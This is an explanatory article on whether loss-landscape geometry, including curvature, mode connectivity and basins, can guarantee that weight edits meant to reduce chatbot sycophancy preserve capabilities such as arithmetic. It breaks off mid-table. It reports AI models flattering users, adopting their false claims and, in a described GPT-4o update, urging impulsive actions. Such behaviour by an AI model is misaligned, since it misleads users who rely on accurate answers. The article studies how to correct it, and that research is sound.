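# Can the geometry of the loss landscape guarantee that editing a model's behaviour preserves its capabilities?

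## What an edit is and what a guarantee would have to say

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which scale and combine the signals passing through the network. Even a small current model has several billion weights. Together they form a vector θ, a point in a space with one dimension per weight. To change the model's behaviour without changing the rest of the program, a developer changes the weights, which moves θ to another point in that space.

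To train a model, the developer picks a dataset and a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions on that data are bad. Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the loss. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight, and each training step shifts the weights a little way downhill. Fine-tuning continues this process from an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. The loss landscape is the loss on a given dataset as a function of all the weights. Each dataset has its own landscape, so the same θ may lie in a valley for arithmetic problems and on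 a slope for legal questions.

A behaviour edit is a change to a model's weights meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. It takes the model from θ to θ + αΔ, where the edit direction Δ lists the change to each weight and the coefficient α sets how far the model moves in that direction. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to flatter its users less, and in particular to stop agreeing with their mistakes, without getting worse at arithmetic. The open question is whether the shape of the arithmetic loss landscape can guarantee that the edit preserves this ability.

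Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, made an edit of this kind to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They targeted factual sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. They collected 512 examples of each model doing this and estimated, for each weight, how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were set to zero. They excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated reductions, about one weight in ten million. In the notation above, Δ is minus the old value at those 1,000 positions and zero everywhere else, and α is 1.

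| Shapira and colleagues' measurements | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to the user, held-out questions (%) | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Gives way when the user pushes back after the answer (%) | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU, academic multiple-choice questions (%) | 57.0 | 57.7 | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| HumanEval+, short programming tasks (%) | 64.0 | 64.6 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
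| Shift towards a correct answer asserted by a reliable source (log-odds) | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The habit weakened considerably, and scores on the standard tests held up apart from drops of three to four points for Qwen. The last row shows the damage, which is that a model that starts with a wrong answer now moves less towards the right one when a textbook or an expert supplies it. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size in the same matrices barely changed the habit, so the effect came from the choice of weights rather than the size of the change. Shapira and colleagues ran no dedicated arithmetic benchmark, so the developer in the example still doesn't know whether such an edit preserves arithmetic.

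### Why edits to deployed models need a guarantee

Developers make such changes often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch, each involving new training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes to the tone or style of its Instant chat models on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. The May update is directly relevant to the running example because, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, an OpenAI research lead named sycophancy among the things it improved.

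Nobody can retest everything after each change. The GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release and concluded that its evaluations won't catch everything.

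An edit can also disturb a safeguard that is not obviously related to the edit's purpose. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had changed the model to improve the length of its responses, and automated monitoring had picked up an increase in content flags. A guarantee for safety edits therefore has to cover safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, as well as useful skills, such as arithmetic, and the mathematics is the same for both.

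### The guarantee and its four blanks

The guarantee sought is that, for every capability c on a named list,

L_c(θ + αΔ) ≤ L_c(θ) + ε.

Here L_c is the loss on the capability set for c (the reference data that represent that ability), and ε is a small tolerance. Only increases in loss count against an edit, because a lower loss is an improvement. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define the basin around a minimum as the set of weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. If the original model's loss replaces the minimum as the reference level, the condition requires the edited model to stay in the basin of every listed capability. The inequality has a definite meaning only once the capabilities, directions, distance and tolerance are specified.

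Whether an edit satisfies a guarantee can depend solely on which capabilities the guarantee covers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the edit would have roughly satisfied a guarantee covering only arithmetic and refusals. Only the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. But errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

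Pooling the capabilities also hides failures. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) minimises the loss on the desired edit, subject to the capability loss, a single average over a reference dataset, changing by at most ε. If arithmetic makes up one per cent of that dataset and the loss on everything else stays fixed, the arithmetic loss can rise by 100ε without violating the constraint. Setting a separate limit for each capability prevents this, but requires listing the capabilities.

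In terms of directions, the weakest guarantee covers a single vector Δ that the developer has already computed. A stronger one covers every direction in some subspace, as curvature constraints try to do, and the strongest covers every direction. The weakest is enough for a developer with one finished edit, but one who plans to keep fine-tuning needs more, because the training data will determine the direction as training proceeds.

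A guarantee most easily becomes empty when it covers only a very short distance. Since the loss is continuous, some tiny α always satisfies the inequality. The guarantee is useful only if it permits an α large enough to reduce the flattery, and work on certified distances must meet the same standard.

We need to translate the tolerance into performance. A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token by about 10%, and a rise of 0.5 lowers it by about 40%. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) saw rises of both sizes in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. When they fine-tuned small language models on computer code, the loss on the original training data rose by about 0.5, or by 0.1 if the original training had favoured flat regions. Arithmetic is more sensitive to a rise in loss than average text, because one wrong digit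 makes the whole answer wrong. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit result right, independently of the others, the whole result is right about 90% of the time. If the chance per digit falls to 95%, which raises the loss by only 0.04 per digit, the whole result is right about 60% of the time.

### Three strengths of claim

Even with every blank filled, people can assert the inequality on different grounds. The strongest is a theorem whose premises someone can check for the model at hand. Song and Zheng give a simple example for two models θ₁ and θ₂. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L per unit of distance, then the loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². They also assume that the gradient is nearly zero at both models, though smoothness alone is enough for this bound.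 If θ₁ is the original model and θ₂ is the edited one, the theorem covers the edit applied at half strength. But L has to hold everywhere along the line between the models, so measuring curvature at a few points does not establish it, and a safely high estimate of L may be so large that the bound allows almost any damage.

A statistical certificate bounds the risk of being wrong rather than ruling it out. Suppose a tester draws 500 arithmetic problems at random from a stated source, after the edit is final, and counts the edited model's errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error rate on that source exceeds the measured rate by more than 5.5 percentage points. With 10,000 problems, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. This approach is attractive because it requires no assumptions about the network. But the certificate covers only the source sampled and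 the model tested, so another edit requires a new sample.

Most of what researchers know about loss landscapes is of a third kind, regularities observed in experiments. For example, Song and Zheng report that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to lie in the same basin. Such a regularity can be very dependable without providing a bound for the next model.

The three are easiest to confuse when a proof concerns an approximation of the loss. Ikram and colleagues list "strict control of capability loss" among the advantages of their quadratic constraint. The constraint strictly controls the quadratic approximation, but whether the real loss follows that approximation closely enough is an empirical question. Their headline result of less than 1% average degradation across benchmarks is also empirical.

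### The landscape close to the model

Nearly every geometric argument about edits begins from the same approximation of L_c near θ. Writing Δ for the whole move, coefficient included, the second-order expansion is

L_c(θ + Δ) ≈ L_c(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The vector g is the gradient of L_c at θ. The term gᵀΔ multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the loss in that weight and sums the results. It would equal the change in loss if the landscape were a tilted plane. Shapira and colleagues chose their 1,000 weights using this term alone, since zeroing a single weight w changes the loss by roughly −w times the slope in that weight. They then measured all the effects on the edited models.

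H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which records how the slope in each weight changes as each weight changes. The term ½ΔᵀHΔ is the part of the change in loss due to curvature. Watts and colleagues rewrite it as half the squared distance moved times the curvature in the direction of the move, and that curvature can differ greatly between directions. Suppose a model has two weights and the loss has no slope at the starting point, with curvature 100 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. A step of 0.1 along the first raises the loss by 0.5. The same step along the second raises it by 0.00005, and it would take a step of 10 in that direction to raise the loss by 0.5. An edit that reduced flattery by moving along the second weight would therefore barely raise the loss.

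A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that even a common substitute, the Fisher matrix, takes too much compute and memory to estimate and store in full for large language models. For one known Δ, however, a standard technique yields ΔᵀHΔ with only as much compute as a few gradient computations. Checking a finished edit to second order therefore takes much less compute than mapping all the safe directions in advance.

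Many papers drop the slope term. *LAARA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, does so because a pretrained model sits approximately at a minimum, where g is zero. Ikram and colleagues object that developers typically do not train large language models to convergence, and that the capability loss is only a proxy for the loss used in pretraining. Dropping the term is also harder to justify when the guarantee covers a named list of capabilities, because at a minimum of the total training loss the gradients of the separate capabilities sum to zero, but each one need not be zero. An edit that reduces flattery may therefore follow a direction that steeply increases the loss on arithmetic, and for short steps this slope does more harm than curvature.

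Curvature also makes edits interact. If two edits each raise the loss by the same small amount through the quadratic term, applying both can raise it by four times that amount when they point the same way. In its early assessment of the April 2025 update, OpenAI similarly said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. Those were changes to the training process rather than vectors added together, so the expansion is only an analogy for what happened.

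The expansion leaves out a remainder that grows with the cube of the distance. The usual assumption for bounding it, which *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) states explicitly, is that the Hessian changes at a limited rate near θ. If that rate is at most M per unit of distance, the remainder is at most M‖Δ‖³/6. Doubling α doubles the slope term, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight. Knowing M would turn the approximation into a proven bound, but M is no easier to establish for a large network than L was.

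Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic prediction directly rather than proving it. They fine-tuned models of 60 million weights on code, then compared the observed loss on the original training distribution with the loss predicted for each run's actual Δ. The prediction was usually too high, which is the safer direction for an error. It was close at small fine-tuning learning rates, and became less accurate at higher rates and in models pretrained on more data. They caution that low curvature gives no theoretical guarantee beyond the radius where a quadratic fits the loss well. Past that radius, the derivatives at θ don't determine the loss, so researchers have to measure it along the path between the original and edited weights, as they do when studying mode connectivity, the existence of a low-loss path between two trained models.

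## When two trained models are joined by a path of low loss

When a developer applies a behaviour edit at increasing strength, the model moves along the straight line from its original weights to the edited ones. Researchers have measured the loss along many straight lines in weight space, mostly between two models that they trained separately. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the line between them has no loss barrier on a given dataset when

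L((1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≤ (1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂) for every t from 0 to 1.

Two models' weights can be mixed in any proportion to make a new network. The height of the barrier between the models is the largest amount, over all proportions, by which the new network's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two models' losses. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, call two models linearly mode connected if this height is approximately zero and the two models have comparable losses.

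In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) studied a network with two weights that computes w₁w₂x. It should output 1 when x is 1, so its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give zero error. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.25, the output is about 1.56 and the error is about 0.32, so the straight line has a barrier. But the curve w₁w₂ = 1 also joins them, with zero error all the way. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't show that two models lie in separate low-loss regions. The zero-error points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) do lie in separate regions, because w₁ must pass through zero on any path between them, and the error there is 1.

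### Curved paths between separately trained models

In 2018 two groups independently found low-loss curves between much larger networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error of one pair rose to 90% in the middle of the straight line, which is no better than guessing. To go round the barrier they used a quadratic curve,

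φ(t) = (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)m + t²θ₂,

where m is a third set of weights that bends the path away from the straight line. They kept θ₁ and θ₂ fixed and trained only m. At each step they drew a random t between 0 and 1, built the network with weights φ(t), computed its loss on some training data and moved m downhill. By the chain rule, the gradient for m is 2t(1−t) times the gradient at φ(t), so the middle of the curve influences m most and the ends don't influence it at all. This procedure lowers the average loss over the curve, which a narrow bump could survive, so the loss along the finished curve still needs measuring.

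Garipov and colleagues found that training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the curve for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. A path of two straight segments with one trained bend also worked. The path isn't unique. When they trained the bend twice with different random seeds for another network, the two bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, treated the path as an elastic band, a chain of intermediate networks that they pushed downhill only at right angles to the band. For a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose from 0.04 at the trained models to 0.30 at the highest point of the path. The test loss rose only from 1.64 to 1.66, and the test error by about two percentage points. If the loss were allowed to rise by at most 0.1, this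 path would fail on the training data but pass on the test data.

Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity, and the two-weight example shows how this could work. Suppose the network gets a second pair of weights and computes (w₁w₂ + v₁v₂)x, starting from w = (1, 1) and v = (0, 0). Both w weights can shrink to 0 while v₁v₂ grows to 1, then grow again with negative signs while v shrinks back to (0, 0). The sum can stay at 1 throughout, so the network reaches w = (−1, −1) without any error on the way, which was impossible with two weights. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) also found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many separately trained models.

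These curves do little to protect capabilities during a behaviour edit. A developer who adds αΔ to the weights moves along the straight line between the endpoints, where the networks can be useless even if a low-loss curve connects the same endpoints. To follow the curve instead, the developer would have to train m on data for every capability the path should preserve, which is closer to retraining the model than to editing it.

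### Straight lines after a shared start

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for conditions under which the error stays roughly flat along the straight line between two trained models. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with its own random data order and image distortions. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

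With k = 0, only a small network for handwritten digits passed. For the others, the error in the middle of the path rose to the level of guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. But a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 passed once the copies had shared the first 3% of training, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, passed once they had shared the first 20%. Frankle and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split, and the results were indistinguishable, which suggests that later copies didn't pass just because they had less time to drift apart.

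Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share all of their pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet and fine-tuned two copies on the same new task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising sketches. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned copies, but clear barriers between networks trained on the new task from random weights, even when both networks started from the same random weights. On clip art, the fine-tuned copies were 178 apart in weight space and the networks trained from random weights were 822 apart. On X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the difference in barriers.

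Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned copies of a model stay in one basin. They define a basin as a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Within the set, the loss must differ from its mean by at most ε on average, and just outside the set it must be higher by at least 2ε on average. Because the loss conditions only constrain averages, a basin can still contain some models with high loss, so showing that an edited model lies in one would not bound that model's loss.

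Paths of low loss can also connect language models. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5, a language model from Google. Loss stayed low along the straight line between copies that saw the data in a different order or started with different random noise in their weights. It also stayed low when each copy trained on a different half of the dataset, so the connection doesn't depend on memorising the same examples. The researchers also tested adapters, small modules that a developer inserts into a model and trains while the other weights stay fixed. When two sets of adapters started from different random weights, performance dropped significantly in the middle of the line, although a trained curve could still connect them.

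An edited model shares all of the original's training up to the edit, so these results make it quite likely that the loss stays flat along the line between the two. But most of the experiments compared two fine-tuned copies of one model, on the task both were trained on. With a behaviour edit, the comparison is between the original model and its edited copy, and the developer cares about abilities that the edit's training data may not cover at all.

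### Lines that start from random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues studied the straight line from a network's random initial weights to its trained weights, rather than a line between two trained models. They found that the training loss usually fell smoothly along it, a pattern researchers now call monotonic linear interpolation. But even in these first experiments, one image classifier had a low, wide barrier near its initial weights, and the line for one generative model passed through a second minimum with high loss.

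Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, made the property fail systematically by encouraging the weights to move far from their initial values. It held for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on random batches of data. It often failed with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and large learning rates could also make it fail. They also proved a sufficient condition for the property under squared error. As the weights move along the line, the network's output traces a curve. If that curve ends at the target and its direction turns through less than 90 degrees in total, the loss falls all the way along the line.

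Even where the property holds, it does not show that abilities are preserved along the line, because the network at one end has none. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with larger networks. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the error stayed at the level of guessing along the line until it reached the trained weights. A move from the trained weights back toward the initial ones had therefore removed all the network's accuracy by the first measured point. So even if the loss never rises on the way to the trained weights, there may be almost no room to move away from them without losing accuracy.

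### Different weights, same function

Part of the barrier between separately trained models comes from the order of their neurons, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged but moves it to another point in weight space. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The incoming and outgoing weights are both 1 for the first neuron and both −1 for the second, so the network outputs x for any input x. Swapping the neurons doesn't change this, but halfway between the two versions every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

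A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, so two separately trained networks will almost never end up with the same one. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains the loss barriers between them, and that separately trained models would lie in a single basin if their neurons were suitably reordered. According to Theus and colleagues, formal proofs of the conjecture have been hard to find, so recent work looks for experimental support instead.

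In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues turned the idea into practical methods called Git Re-Basin. One of them, weight matching, pairs neurons in the two networks so that their incoming and outgoing weights are as similar as possible overall. The best pairing in one layer depends on the pairings in neighbouring layers, and finding the best combination exactly is computationally intractable, so the algorithm solves one layer at a time with the others fixed, and repeats. Another method trains the reordering to reduce the loss, and it removed the barrier between image classifiers of a modified standard design.

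Reordering neurons isn't enough for transformers, the design behind current language models, because other changes also leave their function intact. The layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. If we first rewrite the normalisation steps slightly, we can rotate this list and adjust every matrix that reads or writes it without changing the output. We can also reorder attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Within a head, some matrices affect the output only through their product, so the head can have very different weights and compute the same function, as (2, ½) and (½, 2) did in the two-weight network.

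Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align small transformers. They began with weight matching, then repeatedly mixed the two models near the midpoint, measured the loss of the mixture, and adjusted the reorderings and rotations to lower it. This removed the barrier between small image models and cut the barrier between two small language models on BookCorpus from 4.35 to 0.41. With reordering alone, the language models' barrier fell only to 1.58.

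Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extend the method to much larger models. They also add transformations inside the attention heads and transform both models instead of one. They prove that transforming both gives no extra freedom, so its advantage must come from easier optimisation. Most of their language models are from Pythia, a family that EleutherAI trained in pairs, with one model trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. OLMo is another open language model.

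| Pair of models | Barrier measured on | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers (Theus and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformers (Li and Shen) | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 4.60 | 0.23 |
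| Pythia, 6.9 billion (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The last two rows show that model size alone doesn't determine how much the loss rises between two trained models. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises from about 13 at the ends of the path to 15.7 in the middle for the largest Pythia pair, and from about 11 to 52 for OLMo. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the initial weights and the course of training also matter.

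The Pythia figures also make the path look a little flatter than it is. A tenth of the way along the line from either end, perplexity falls to about 9.8, well below that of both original models, probably because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the mixtures adapted to that kind of text. Measured from this lower level, the loss rises by almost 0.5 by the midpoint, rather than by 0.18.

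The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also makes a difference. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, a standard choice for large models, with the newer Muon, using GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights trained on five text datasets. After alignment, straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer had loss barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Adding one trained bend to the path lowered every barrier to 0.06 or less. A path with a bend also connected a somewhat larger AdamW model, with a loss of 3.51, to a Muon model with a loss of 3.48, and the loss at the reported points between them never exceeded 3.55.

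Zhang and colleagues also proved that if a network's single hidden layer is wide enough, all the zero-loss solutions within a given optimizer's limit on weight size form one connected set. Each optimizer limits the weights in its own way. For Muon, a sufficient width is four times the number of different patterns in which the training examples can switch a neuron on and off. With 1,000 examples and ten features in general position, that is more than 10²² neurons. The theorem therefore doesn't cover practical networks, although connectivity may well appear at much smaller widths. They also constructed a dataset for a network with two neurons on which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½.

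A developer who fine-tunes a model or changes a few of its weights doesn't need this alignment, because the edited model normally keeps the original order of neurons. The symmetries matter when the edit direction comes from a separately trained model, for example as a task vector (the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before). Without alignment, that direction may change the wrong neurons.

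### What a flat line leaves out

Suppose that a developer has made a chatbot less flattering and finds no barrier between the original and edited models on the arithmetic capability set. With θ as the original weights and θ + Δ as the edited ones, the barrier condition becomes

L_c(θ + αΔ) ≤ (1−α)L_c(θ) + αL_c(θ + Δ).

If the full edit raises the arithmetic loss by at most ε, then every weaker version of the edit, with α between 0 and 1, raises it by at most αε. The developer can therefore choose the strength of the edit later without losing the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on testing the edited model at full strength. If the full edit ruins arithmetic, the right-hand side of the condition is also large, so the condition can still hold along the whole path. The condition also places no limit on the loss beyond α = 1.

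Qin and colleagues observed a decline of this kind. They fine-tuned two copies of T5 on different datasets for the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Along the line from the first copy to the second, performance on the first dataset fell almost steadily while performance on the second rose, and neither dropped much below its lower endpoint value. Such a path can still have a barrier under some papers' definitions. Frankle and colleagues, like Li and Shen, subtract the average of the two endpoint values from the highest value on the path. If the loss climbs in a straight line from 1 to 3, the barrier is 1 by their definition and 0 by the condition above.

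The average loss in the condition, like any pooled loss, can barely change when a single skill is badly damaged. Suppose a skill covers 1% of the data, and its loss rises from 1 to 3 while the loss on everything else stays at 1. The average rises only to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, but the typical probability of the right token on that skill falls from 37% to 5%. If the loss on the other 99% of the data also fell by about 0.02, the average wouldn't rise at all. Even without that fall, a rise of 0.02 is small compared with the barriers that researchers report as low.

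Li and Shen's own tests show that a mixture of two models can perform much worse than the original even when the barrier is low. For the Pythia pair with a billion weights, the barrier on WikiText was 0.23. The original model answered 83.9% of the questions correctly on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, while the aligned mixture answered 64.4%. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 37.2% on easy school science questions, and from 71.0% to 56.4% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, which is not far above guessing. Li and Shen think that training the alignment further might narrow the gap. Until it does, a low barrier on general text is weak evidence that a model in the middle of the line has kept its abilities.

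The condition also covers every t, while the measurements cover only a few. Li and Shen measured eleven points on each line, dividing it into ten equal pieces. The smoothness bound for two models also applies to each pair of neighbouring points. Because it grows with the square of the distance, the bound on an undetected rise in loss between neighbouring points is a hundred times smaller than for the whole line. This much tighter bound is useful only with a valid smoothness constant.

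A developer can deal with most of these problems by measuring each capability separately, at full strength and at enough points in between. Even then, equal loss doesn't imply equal behaviour. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a trained network and another network on the same low-loss curve. Once the second network was 40% of the way along the curve, the pair made as few errors as a pair of independently trained networks. Averaging identical predictions changes nothing, so the two networks must have differed in which images they got wrong. Connected models can even rely on different mechanisms for the same task.

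## Why models on the same low-loss path can behave differently

The loss on a dataset depends only on a model's answers, and different methods can produce the same answers. An image classifier might recognise cows by their shape or by the grass around them. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, both methods give a low loss, and the difference appears only on a photograph of a cow somewhere without grass. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a low-loss path can connect two models that differ in this way.

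### Models that ignore the same changes

Lubana and colleagues describe each input as the product of several independent factors, such as the object's shape and the background. A change gives one factor a new value and leaves the others alone. A model ignores a change if the loss stays the same when someone makes that change, with random values, throughout the dataset. If I(θ) is the set of changes that the model with weights θ ignores, two models are mechanistically similar when

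I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

A chatbot's answer can depend on what the user claims to believe. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and adds that the result is surely 398. A model that does the multiplication gives 408 whatever number the user suggests, while a flattering model may agree with the user. Both models can have the same low loss on a dataset in which users always suggest the right number.

The definition depends on which changes are listed, just as a guarantee depends on which capabilities are listed. If the list covers only backgrounds, two models that respond differently to colour can still count as similar. Lubana and colleagues also offer a proof that testing one change at a time is enough, because a model unaffected by two changes separately is also unaffected by both together. The proof assumes that each change has no effect even on inputs that the other has already altered. A model that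 takes a majority vote among three clues doesn't meet this condition. Corrupting any one clue leaves its answer the same, but corrupting two can change it, so a developer who tests changes one at a time could miss this kind of backup mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues planted artificial cues in standard image datasets to control which factor a network relied on. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a box of three by three pixels whose position depended on the class, so the box alone was enough to identify the class. In CIFAR-100, the colour and position of the box together gave the class. For a third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing, with one type of clothing for each class. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, so networks trained on many cues came to depend on them.

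The researchers then measured accuracy on four versions of the test images. The first had the usual cue, the second had no cue, and the third had a random cue that no longer indicated the class. The fourth kept the usual cue but put a random photograph behind it, so only the cue indicated the class.

### Curves can connect different mechanisms

If two models both have zero loss on a dataset and the network has enough spare neurons, a continuous zero-loss path connects them. Lubana and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem, which needs only one more neuron per layer than the minimum for zero loss but also restricts the function each neuron computes. The theorem concerns the network's outputs on the dataset, so it applies no matter which features the two models use to produce them.

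Simple curves were enough in practice. Lubana and colleagues trained the quadratic curve of Garipov and colleagues between a network that relied on cues and one that had never seen any. The straight line between the two networks had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the neurons, but accuracy stayed high along the curve on images like those used to train it. When they randomised the cue, accuracy changed along the curve because the networks on it relied on the cue to different degrees.

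"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that a straight low-loss path connects any two models with similar mechanisms, once the models are aligned to account for symmetries such as the order of neurons. The paper does not claim the converse, that models connected by such a path have similar mechanisms. It notes that the converse fails for linear systems of equations, where every mixture of two exact solutions is also an exact solution.

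For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that x₁, x₂ and the correct output are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero error, and so does every point between them, such as (½, ½). But the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. An edit that moves along the line from one to the other replaces the mechanism completely without raising the loss, so a developer can't tell from a flat loss curve whether the mechanism has changed.

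Lubana and colleagues prove a restricted version of the converse, for a network with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of its neurons' outputs. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes with it. If two zero-loss models rely on features of different complexity, no straight zero-loss path connects them, however their neurons are reordered.

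As the weights move along a straight line, each neuron's output for a given example also follows a straight line, except for an upward bend where the neuron switches on or off. The network averages its neurons' outputs, and averaging can't cancel upward bends, so the network's output stays correct along the whole path only if no neuron switches on or off for any training example. Models that use features of different complexity have different neurons active on the same examples, so some neurons have to switch. The argument fails for ordinary networks because some of their outgoing weights are negative, so bends in opposite directions can cancel.

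Lubana and colleagues present this theorem as support for their conjecture, but it proves the opposite direction, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. The evidence for the conjecture itself is mostly experimental.

### Fine-tuning that keeps the shortcut

Much of that evidence comes from networks trained on images with cues and then fine-tuned on images without them. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on images with cues, and both networks relied on the cue. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue. A barrier also appeared at low learning rates if every original training image had contained a cue. In that case, the original network had learned nothing useful from the photographs themselves, so fine-tuning had to produce a new mechanism.

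Lubana and colleagues turned this pattern into a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately puts a barrier between the original model and the edited one. With θ_C as the original weights, the method minimises

L_clean(θ) + average over t of |1 − L_cue((1−t)θ + tθ_C)| + R(θ)/K.

L_clean is the loss on a small dataset without cues. The middle term mixes the two models, usually in roughly equal proportions, and pushes the mixture's loss on images with cues towards 1. R is the sum, over the K classes, of the squared differences between the network's average internal representations of images with and without the cue. Reducing R pushes the network towards processing both kinds of image in the same way.

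In the experiment below, 60% of the CIFAR-10 images used in the original training had cues. Each method then used the same 2,500 images without cues. The last row shows results for networks trained only on those 2,500 images.

| Lubana and colleagues' accuracies (%) | No cue | Usual cue | Random cue | Usual cue, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
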